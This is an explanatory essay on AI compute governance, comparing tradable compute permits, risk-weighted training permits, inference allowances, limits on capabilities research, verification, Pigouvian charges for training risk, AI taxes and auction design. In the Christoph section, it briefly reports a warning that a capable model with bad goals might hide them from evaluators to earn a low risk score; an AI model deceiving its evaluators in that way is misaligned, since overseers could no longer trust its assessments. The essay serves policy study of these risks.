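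*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators think is fine, and the two presidents settle the dispute through bargaining and threats. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present one. This defence is weaker for the permits than for the rest of the deal, because the governments must agree on a number for the cap every year.

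*Redistributive Policies* treats the permits as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. If a robot costs $50,000 to make, a $200,000 permit works like a 400% tax on building it. The permit is harder to evade than a tax on profits, because the company pays before the robot is built and can't avoid the charge by later moving income abroad. The basic income would make incomes more equal, but the same few people would still own the robots and chips.

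The authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan. The summary of Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Christoph proposes rationing training instead of hardware. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for them. Developers would need permits in proportion to a run's compute multiplied by a risk score, which better safeguards would lower.

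Christoph gives no prices, so this example assumes that a permit covers 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $5 million. A run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP needs 20 permits at a multiplier of 1. It needs 10 permits, costing $50 million, at a multiplier of 0.5, and 40 permits, costing $200 million, at a multiplier of 2. A developer that could lower its multiplier from 2 to 0.5 by spending less than $150 million on safety would save money.

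Christoph says independent evaluations would inform the multiplier but doesn't say who would set it. Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs permits before training, when there is no finished model to test. The regulator could judge the developer's previous model and its security, or apply a high multiplier at first and return some permits after an evaluation.

Each 0.1 reduction in the multiplier is worth $10 million on this run, so a developer has good reason to look for a lenient evaluator or train its model to pass the known tests. Kokotajlo warns in the interview that a capable model with bad goals might hide them until it no longer needs to. Such a model could receive a low multiplier because it is dangerous enough to deceive its evaluators. Christoph compares the scheme to bank capital rules, which require more capital against riskier assets, and acknowledges that those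 rules also invite gaming.

The multiplier also changes how much training the cap allows. At a multiplier of 1, 200 permits cover 2×10²⁷ FLOP, and at 0.5 they cover twice as much. The increase makes sense if the runs are half as risky, but if evaluators have only become more lenient, the cap has loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it.

A fixed cap on training compute would become less restrictive as algorithms improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer could do with one permit next year what takes three and a half today. The regulator would have to cut the cap by about 71% a year to hold constant what developers could achieve under it.

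The permits would do little to slow algorithmic improvements, because they cover high-stakes runs and not the many smaller experiments that produce those improvements. If a regulator delays large runs while research continues, unused improvements accumulate, and the next approved run may produce a sudden jump in capabilities. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a software overhang. Rivals could also copy the improvements during the delay.

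Some critics, such as Frazier and Reddie (2025) in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, reject compute as a measure of risk altogether. They argue that a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large general one. The multiplier addresses this only for runs above the permit threshold, because even a very dangerous run below it needs no permit. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and proposes using the permits alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

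### Free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi have different aims. They want to reduce AI's emissions and help universities and small companies compete. They estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily queries use about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and cause about 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a day. Their system would limit the power that large companies use to run models for customers. It gives each company a number of allowances, A:

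A = O × B × C

O is the amount of inference the company does. B is a benchmark for how much electricity each unit of computation should need. C is an adjustment, normally 1, which the regulator could lower if a company uses dirty power, broke the rules last year or acts like a monopolist.

Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computation, and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, so each gets 100 allowances. The first company's efficient machines need only 80 allowances, while the second's need 120. The first can sell its spare 20 to the second or save them for another year. Bornstein and Bedi hope such sales will help efficient startups survive.

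The formula does not fix the total. If both companies double their inference, O doubles and they eventually receive twice as many allowances, unless the regulator tightens the benchmark. The free allowances also partly subsidise growth, as free permits tied to output do for a European steelworks.

To show that computation would still fall, Bornstein and Bedi model a company choosing how much of it, x, to use:

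1. More computation improves the model's answers. They write the remaining loss as 1/xᵏ, where k measures how quickly computation reduces it. Each unit costs a.
2. Without allowances, the company minimises 1/xᵏ + ax. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).
3. With allowances, it can sell any it doesn't need at a price b per unit. Using a unit now costs a + b, because the company also gives up a sale.
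4. The best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller whenever b is above zero.

For example, if k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company uses 10 units without allowances and about 7.1 with an allowance price of 0.01. The second formula doesn't include the number of free allowances, so extra allowances make the company richer but don't change how much computation it uses, as Coase's argument would predict.

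Bornstein and Bedi then plot the two formulas for a range of costs, once with b fixed at 0.01 and once with b equal to the square root of a. Computation is always lower with allowances. They also find that a company can end up better off if it receives enough allowances, which in the example means enough for at least 8.3 units. The plots show the model's predictions and don't test whether real companies behave that way.

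The model's weakness is that it assumes a price for allowances instead of deriving one. Suppose every company is like the one in the example and gets allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each would want to sell allowances for about 3 units and none would want to buy, so the price would fall to zero and each would use 10 units again. If each instead got allowances for 5 units, the price would rise to 0.03 and each would use 5. The total number of allowances therefore matters, because it determines the price. The companies also can't all gain in this model, since every sale is another company's purchase.

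Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they think a limit on all AI computation would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to leading research. They also argue that inference earns companies most of their revenue and causes a disproportionate share of emissions. They choose free allocation so that companies won't move abroad to avoid buying allowances. These are reasonable choices for a policy about electricity. But a company with a fixed number of chips might respond by moving some from serving customers to training, which would make the system counterproductive if training is the main danger.

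### Larsen and Dean's limit on research

Larsen and Dean, who also worked on Plan A, would shift compute in the opposite direction by limiting capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. This research includes training, experiments, data preparation, and the inference that supports them. The table shows their example of how a company's compute is divided before and after such a limit. The first row includes customers' conversations that the company later trains on.

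| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15% from January 2027 would add a year before an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the extra year to set up Plan A or a nearly complete pause.

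Simple arithmetic also gives a delay of about a year. Going from 66% to 15% divides the example company's research compute by 4.4. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the old level after about 13 months and keeps growing as fast as before. A percentage limit thus causes a setback but does not permanently slow growth. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast.

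The limit needs no auction or price estimate, but it allocates research in proportion to each company's chips. Based on December 2025 estimates, OpenAI could use about 255,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research and SpaceXAI about 90,000. Even if SpaceXAI had a better use for another 50,000, it couldn't buy the right to use them.

Companies might get around the ban on resale by merging. A laboratory with a million chips and few customers could use 150,000 for capabilities research. If it merged with a cloud company that had 5 million chips serving customers, the combined company could use 900,000. The rules would have to stop chips that already serve customers from creating new research rights.

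Other versions adjust the limit as circumstances change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government measure the capability of the best models and change the required allocations accordingly. IFP, an American think tank, would move resources out of automated AI research only after that research passes a danger threshold. This avoids slowing down too early, but someone has to notice in time that the threshold has been passed.

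Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if companies agreed on such a limit themselves, American antitrust law could treat the agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. A government-imposed limit would carry less of this risk.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute would probably shrink the United States' lead over China but not eliminate it. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, so a year's delay would be longer than the American lead. But slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy, and the article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

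### What a permit system has to measure

According to Lifland, auditors need to establish that the compute they can see does what the company claims, and that the company has no compute they can't see. The longer version of the research limit, by Dean and Larsen (2026), describes how this could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the chip type, the hours, who ran it, and the model or data involved.
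2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. A job that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research.
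5. An outside auditor checks the report.

Dean and Larsen say that this basic version would be unreliable if companies tried to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research, the most allowed, might really be using 21%, which is 40% over the limit.

The other proposals need different measurements. Plan A's permits mainly require inspectors to count machines. Chips are the easiest to count because so few factories make them. Christoph's regulator has to know how much compute went into each model. Bornstein and Bedi's regulator has to measure the electricity used for inference and training separately, though both often happen in the same building. A company gains under their system by reporting inference as training, and under Larsen and Dean's by reporting research as customer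 service.

Plan A's supporters are optimistic about counting chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips by using sales records and locating large data centres, which are easy to spot. Outside researchers have located far fewer chips, but they can't force companies to open their records. The Rodriguez and Cox interview puts the cost of the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion, and estimates that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

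Better measurement also reduces privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to most of what people and companies ask AI to do. The scenario allows some private inference, but the critic argues that nothing would stop a government from dropping that provision.

### Splitting runs and hiding compute

A permit requirement that starts at a threshold gives developers a reason to split their training runs. Suppose runs above 10²⁶ FLOP need permits at the earlier price. Permits for a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP would cost $100 million at a multiplier of 1. The developer could avoid this charge by training the same model in three stages of about 7×10²⁵ FLOP, saving it after each stage and registering each stage as a new run.

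To prevent developers from avoiding a limit by splitting up training, the regulator has to add up all the compute in a model's history. It also has to decide how much compute to count when a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers. Splitting doesn't help under Plan A, which counts hardware, or under Larsen and Dean's limit, which covers all of a company's research compute.

Christoph would enforce permits with random audits and escalating penalties. If audits catch one evader in ten, the fine for avoiding $100 million of permits must exceed $1 billion to make evasion unprofitable on average. Such a fine would be less of a deterrent to a startup that couldn't pay it.

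Lifland points out that a company might also use another company's public models for its own AI research, which the seller would record as serving customers. Two rivals could even work on each other's research problems, and both would appear to be within their limits. Auditors would therefore need to see what large customers do with the models they rent.

Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres shows how easily compute crosses borders. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's AI compute was in data centres abroad. For compute suited to training the most advanced models, the share was about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. An American rule of 16 November now requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s.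 The rule restricts these companies through chip suppliers because the United States doesn't control the foreign data centres. But it doesn't yet cover Chinese companies renting inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

An American developer facing a permit requirement could rent compute abroad in the same way. Larsen and Dean's limit would cover all the compute a company uses worldwide, but the company might evade it by letting a foreign partner do the research or by leaving some rented machines out of its report. A rule that covers only data centres in one country would be easier to enforce, but companies could avoid it much more easily by renting elsewhere.

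Some chips would stay hidden under any system. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate is hard to reconcile with rapid progress in software. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, then after a little over three years, 1.5% of today's chips could do what all of them can do now.

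Ordinary consumer chips could also supply compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes what governments would do under Plan A if production of these chips headed towards twice its present level. They would extend the tradable permits to consumer chips, require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or combine the two by requiring permits only for chips without the redesign.

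## Setting a price for the external cost of a training run

None of the four proposals for rationing compute would charge developers for the harm training does. A government could charge for this harm without a cap, by setting a price per unit of training compute and letting anyone who pays it train. Under Pigou's rule, the price should equal the external cost of one more unit, so the regulator would need to know how much worse off a run makes everyone else.

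### What goes into the price

Electricity and pollution are the easiest part to price. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 750 million litres of water, and emitted the equivalent of 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. At the EPA's 2023 figure of $190 a tonne, those emissions did about $28.5 million of damage, or 6% of the cost of the run. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips, which is about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The climate damage was then about $0.8 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with about $14 million for the run itself.

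This part of the price would need regular updates. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which halves the electricity per operation in about two years. The regulator would also have to avoid charging for emissions that a carbon price already covers.

Data centres can raise their neighbours' electricity bills too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) treats this as an external cost, but only part of it fits Pigou's definition. When extra demand pushes up the price of power, money is transferred from residents to power companies, which is not an external cost. There is an external cost when a utility builds lines for a data centre that then uses less power than expected, and all the utility's customers pay for capacity nobody needed. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted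 capacity for up to 12 years, which reduces this harm without a charge on compute.

Misuse is harder to price. A powerful model can make cyberattacks cheaper, and the victims bear the losses and pay for extra security, but nobody can reliably forecast which abilities criminals will exploit. There is no record of past catastrophes from accidents or loss of control, so the regulator has to multiply a guessed probability by a guessed loss. It also has to collect the money in advance, because no developer could pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

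A run can also make rival developers less careful. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that competition may push the heads of AI companies to gamble on dangerous systems. Suppose a run carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and two rivals respond by skipping tests, each adding another one-in-a-million risk. The run's external cost is then three times the estimate based on that run alone. But if a rival would have trained an equally dangerous model six months later anyway, the first run mostly brings the risk forward, so its external cost is lower than that estimate.

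The price should be lower when a training run has external benefits. Other companies copy a developer's methods, and scientists may use its models to make discoveries the developer can't charge for. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, has an optional setting in which investors ignore part of the benefit of AI research and so invest too little. Users choose the size of that part, so a regulator can't use the setting to determine how much to subtract. If a run does $10 million of expected harm but gives outsiders $50 million of benefits, the right price is a subsidy of $40 million. However, careless developers can also use the copied methods, so some of these benefits bring further risk.

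### From a probability to a price

Suppose a run of 10²⁷ FLOP adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, about a third of annual US output. The run's expected external cost is $10 million, or $100,000 per 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $1 billion, or $10 million per 10²⁵ FLOP.

The estimate of a $10 trillion loss may be far too low. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. The last column of the table compares each charge with the cost of the run, which would be about $1.4 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation.

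| Chance of disaster | Loss | Expected cost of the run | Charge per 10²⁵ FLOP | Charge relative to the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 trillion | $10 million | $0.1 million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | 71% |
| 1 in a million | $3,400 trillion | $3.4 billion | $34 million | 2.4 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3,400 trillion | $340 billion | $3.4 billion | About 240 times |

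The charge for catastrophe in the first row is smaller than the climate damage from the electricity, and a developer would hardly notice it, while the charge in the last row amounts to a ban. The highest charge is 34,000 times the lowest, whereas the carbon estimates range only from about $1 to about $1,200 a tonne.

### What economic models of AI risk imply

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a society should spend to make extinction less likely. In the main version of the model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade,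 which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The results are high because avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million, and American GDP per person is only about $85,000. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of safety spending buys about $3 of benefit in the main version, but if the risk were 0.1%, it would buy about 30 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but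 it was zero in a third of the simulations.

These figures are for a reduction in the total risk, so a regulator would still have to divide that risk among training runs. Avoiding a 1% risk is worth about $34 trillion to all Americans together. If developers do 10³⁰ FLOP of large-scale training during the dangerous period and each operation contributes equally to that risk, the charge is $340 million per 10²⁵ FLOP. If they do ten times as much training, the charge falls to $34 million.

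Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without AI that can do all human work and by between 5% and 40% with it, but such AI also brings a probability p that everyone dies at once. If the slow future is worth W₀ and the fast one W₁, the two choices are equally good when W₀ = (1 − p)W₁. The highest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁.

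The tolerable risk of extinction depends mainly on θ, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, like η in the carbon calculations. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the tolerable risk is 45% if θ is 1, about 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if θ is 2. When θ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people become, so very fast growth can't make up for much risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner favour values above 1, in line with most studies of individuals, but warn that attitudes to personal risk may not apply to the survival of humanity. Their results are relevant to whether to build such AI at all, but don't give a price for a single run.

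In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly different industries should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Because society learns about the risks over time, industries should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The case for slow adoption is weaker if people learn about harms mainly by using the technology and can easily stop.

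Companies in this model adopt the technology inefficiently when they ignore some of the damage it does. A uniform rule for every industry helps but generally isn't enough, because the same technology can do more damage in some industries than in others. A charge on training compute is a uniform rule, since it is the same whether the AI model will answer customer complaints or run a power grid. Quartz reported that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively concluded that a tax on machine learning might work best alongside restrictions on particular industries.

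Even a charge equal to the true external cost may not be enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that Pigouvian taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they expect. For example, a disaster would also ruin the developer, so a developer that underestimates the risk also underestimates its own expected losses, and a charge for the harm to outsiders doesn't correct that mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator instead decide whether a system needs a controlled trial first, and use the results to approve or withdraw it.

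### Whether compute measures harm

A charge per FLOP assumes that harm rises with compute. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that training compute is a useful sign of risk because it tends to rise with a model's abilities, and regulators can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. But Pistillo and colleagues recommend using it only as a filter to trigger closer scrutiny, which can clear a harmless model flagged by mistake. A charge has no such later check, so regulators have to estimate the amount of harm accurately when they set it.

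Better algorithms weaken a charge just as they loosen a fixed cap. If they improve 3.5-fold a year, the regulator would have to raise a charge of $0.1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP to about $1.2 million after two years to collect the same amount for a model with the same abilities.

Safeguards also differ between developers. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute. One keeps its model on secure servers and blocks dangerous requests, and its run has an expected harm of $10 million. The other publishes its model for anyone to download and modify, and its run has an expected harm of $500 million. Charging both the average, $255 million, overcharges the first and undercharges the second by $245 million each, and neither can reduce its charge by improving its safeguards. Risk multipliers would help only if evaluators could measure the difference in expected harm.

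Harm may also jump when models gain a particular ability. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can help someone design a pandemic virus, which adds $1 billion of expected harm, while smaller models can't. A charge of $10 million per 10²⁵ FLOP is right for that run, but developers would also pay $1 billion in total for ten harmless runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The right charge would be zero up to the threshold and a flat $1 billion beyond it, but nobody knows in advance where the threshold is. When harm rises this steeply, a cap is usually safer than a price.

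The regulator must also decide which compute to charge for. Charging only for final training runs would miss experiments and unreleased models, which use many times as much compute, according to Epoch AI. But charging for all research compute would make safety research more expensive too.

### Taxes on data centres, chips and tokens

Most of the AI taxes now under discussion have aims other than pricing the external cost of a training run. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments, including ten for data centres and two for chips. These options are meant to raise revenue, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and limit corporate power. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government could lose a lot of money if AI replaces workers.

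| Charge | What it counts | Main aim | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity tax | Kilowatt-hours | Local costs and revenue | Misuse and loss of control |
| Chip tax | Chips bought or traded | Revenue or redistribution | What the chips do |
| Token tax | AI output sold to users | Replacing lost taxes on wages | Training |
| Windfall tax | Unusually high profits | Revenue | Developers that lose money |
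| FLOP tax | Computing operations | External cost or revenue | Safeguards and better algorithms |

An electricity tax tracks the harm from power use fairly well, but it doesn't account for the harm a trained model might do, because the rate per kilowatt-hour is the same for streaming films and training a dangerous model. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

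Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax would make all computing more expensive, but once a company has bought its chips, the tax no longer affects whether it uses them for dangerous training or for serving customers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers taxing compute to reduce inequality. If AI can do all essential work, most income will go to the owners of compute and robots, so governments will have to tax those owners.

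A tax on rented compute would favour the largest developers, which can build their own data centres to avoid it. Faivre and Cen therefore suggest also taxing the compute that companies use in their own data centres.

A *token* is a small piece of text, such as part of a word, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens sold to final users, set as a percentage of their price. They want to protect governments and workers from the effects of automation, and they think a token tax would discourage innovation less than a FLOP tax, partly because it does not tax training. Under this surcharge, a developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally would pay nothing.

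Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address catastrophic risks, because such harms are hard to trace to particular uses. But Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable. A windfall tax would collect nothing from a developer that lost money, however dangerous its training runs. A bill from Senator Sanders would instead impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. The fund could share out the gains from AI, but a one-time tax wouldn't raise the cost of later training runs.

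A FLOP tax comes closest to a price for training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions one, but only as a way to penalise inefficient computing.

### The case for a rough price

A rough price may still be better than none. Suppose every unit of compute does the same harm, c, and the government charges p. The straight-line formula for a wrong price then gives a loss proportional to (p − c)². The loss with no charge is proportional to c², so any charge between zero and 2c is better than none.

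A regulator that doesn't know c can charge its expected value. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the external cost is $0.1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP and a 10% chance that it is $10 million. The best charge is then the expected value, $1.09 million, and any charge below $2.18 million is better on average than no charge. These costs must be net of external benefits. If the benefits exceed the harm, any charge makes things worse.

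The present price may even be below zero, because governments subsidise part of the compute they might want to tax. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that states exempt data centres from some taxes. Only some of this money supports AI.

A charge would also be fairly simple to introduce. Tax authorities already collect and audit payments, and Congress can pass a tax by simple majority through the budget reconciliation process, while most other laws can need 60 votes in the Senate. A published rate would help developers plan, whereas legal uncertainty can discourage innovation. As an example, Gans (2024) cites evidence that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability law. The government could adjust the rate as evidence improved, though frequent changes would make it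 less predictable. As a compromise, it could announce in advance that the rate will rise with measured progress in algorithms.

At $1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer would pay $100 million for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 7% of the run's cost. Developers racing each other might pay that and train anyway. The money could still be useful. Congress provided at least $55 million in 2026 for AI research at NIST, the federal standards agency, and one such run would raise almost twice that. But Congress could spend the money on anything unless the law reserved it for oversight.

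To deter large runs, the charge would probably have to be much closer to the run's $1.4 billion cost. A regulator could justify such a charge only if it thought the chance of disaster was around one in 10,000 or the possible loss was far greater than $10 trillion.

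## Auctioning training compute among a few rival developers

If the government charges for compute, any developer that pays can train. If it also caps total compute, some developers have to go without permits, and the companies bidding for them are rivals that know each other well.

### The likely bidders

Five American developers are the most likely bidders for permits for very large training runs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers these five but not yet the leading Chinese laboratories. Its figures for December 2025 include research, training and inference.

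| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A cap on all AI chips would therefore bring many other bidders into the auction, but few others would bid if the cap covered only the largest training runs.

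OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts 2025 spending on cloud computing at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, at least two-thirds of it on training, research and internal use. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that the planned compute spending OpenAI showed investors rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July.

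Permits might be cheap compared with these budgets. At $5 million each, the price assumed earlier for Christoph's plan, 200 permits would cost $1 billion, or 2% of what OpenAI is spending on compute this year. The price would rise if one company tried to buy them all, but the company would still have enough money to try.

The bidders also depend on each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with it, and Amazon and Google have also invested in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). SpaceXAI rents chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can cancel the deal on 90 days' notice. If a rival withdrew its chips, Anthropic might be unable to use all the permits it had won.

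These ties can also make a company want its rival to win. Suppose Anthropic's next training run would cost Google $30 million in lost customers, but Google would earn $40 million from renting Anthropic the chips. Google is better off if Anthropic gets the permit.

### Bidding to keep a rival out

Suppose the government auctions one permit. An established developer, the incumbent, would gain $50 million from using it, while a newcomer, the entrant, would gain $80 million. But if the entrant trains its model, competition will force the incumbent to cut its prices, which moves $60 million of the incumbent's profit to customers.

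The incumbent is therefore willing to pay 110, which is 50 for using the permit and 60 for keeping the entrant out. It outbids the entrant and pays 80. Society loses 30, because the permit produces 50 of value instead of 80. The 60 doesn't count as a loss to society, because customers would have gained what the incumbent lost if the entrant had won.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this incentive for patents in 1982. A monopolist usually earns more than two competing firms earn together, so it has more to lose from competition than an entrant has to gain. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* summarises their result, in which the incumbent patents the invention first and the industry remains a monopoly. The paper questions whether this holds when nobody knows who will succeed in inventing something. In an auction, the highest bidder is certain to get the permit,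 but the entrant's training run might still fail. The less likely the entrant is to succeed, the less the incumbent will pay to stop it.

The winner may not use the permit it buys. Norbäck et al. (2020) describe "sleeping patents", which a firm holds only to keep competitors out. If the incumbent had no use for the permit and the entrant valued it at 55, the incumbent would still buy it to protect its 60. The public would be spared the harm from a training run, but the cap would become tighter without any official having decided to tighten it.

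Blocking gets harder when there are more permits. Suppose there are three, each worth 50 to the incumbent, and the entrant still wants one and will pay 80. To keep the entrant out, the incumbent has to outbid it for all three, which costs 240. It would gain only 210 (150 from using the permits and 60 from avoiding competition), so it does better by letting the entrant have one.

Blocking an entrant is harder when several incumbents share the benefit. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) considers two incumbents who have no use for a licence but would both suffer if an entrant won it. Suppose each would lose 60 and the entrant would pay 40. Either incumbent would rather pay 40 than let the entrant win, but each would prefer the other to pay, so sometimes neither does and the entrant wins. With two licences, the incumbents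 can share the cost by buying one each.

The five AI developers already compete, so each probably has less to protect than a monopolist would. But customers can move quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. The developers also watch how much compute their rivals have. *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* (Tangermann) describes a memo in which OpenAI compared its planned capacity with Anthropic's and said the gap mattered because compute now limits what companies can offer.

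### Large buyers and the price of permits

A large company can also distort a permit market without trying to exclude anyone. *Market power and transferable property rights* (Hahn, 1982) models a market in which a single firm has market power. If the firm starts with more permits than it needs, it sells too few, to keep the price high, and if it starts with too few, it buys too few, to keep the price low. The market works well only if the firm starts with exactly as many permits as it should end up using.

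For example, suppose there are 100 permits. One large developer values its Qth permit at 100 − Q, and a group of small developers together values its Qth permit at the same amount. The best split is 50 permits for the large developer and 50 for the group, at a price of 50. The small developers take the price as given, but the large one knows that its trades change the price.

| Large developer starts with | It ends with | Price | Loss compared with an even split |
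|---|---|---|---|
| 80 permits | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 50 permits | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 permits | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| None, and buys at a uniform-price auction | 33 | 33 | 278 |

The auction does worst here because the large developer has to buy every permit it uses, so it gains the most from pushing the price down. The payment rule in Montero's auction would remove this incentive, but a plain uniform-price auction doesn't.

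Wanting to exclude rivals, however, leads the large developer to buy more permits. Suppose it loses 50 in profit for each permit the small developers get, and that money goes to customers through lower prices. It then buys 50 permits at the auction, which happens to be the right number. If it loses 80 per permit instead, it buys 60, which is too many. A regulator who saw only the bids couldn't tell these cases apart.

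Developers could also collude to keep the price down. Suppose five developers each want up to 30 of the 100 permits and value each permit at 40, and the reserve price is 10. If they bid honestly, the price is 40 and the government collects 4,000. But they could agree to bid 40 for only 20 permits each. They would then bid for exactly 100 permits in total, so the price would stay at 10, the government would collect 1,000, and each developer would gain 600.

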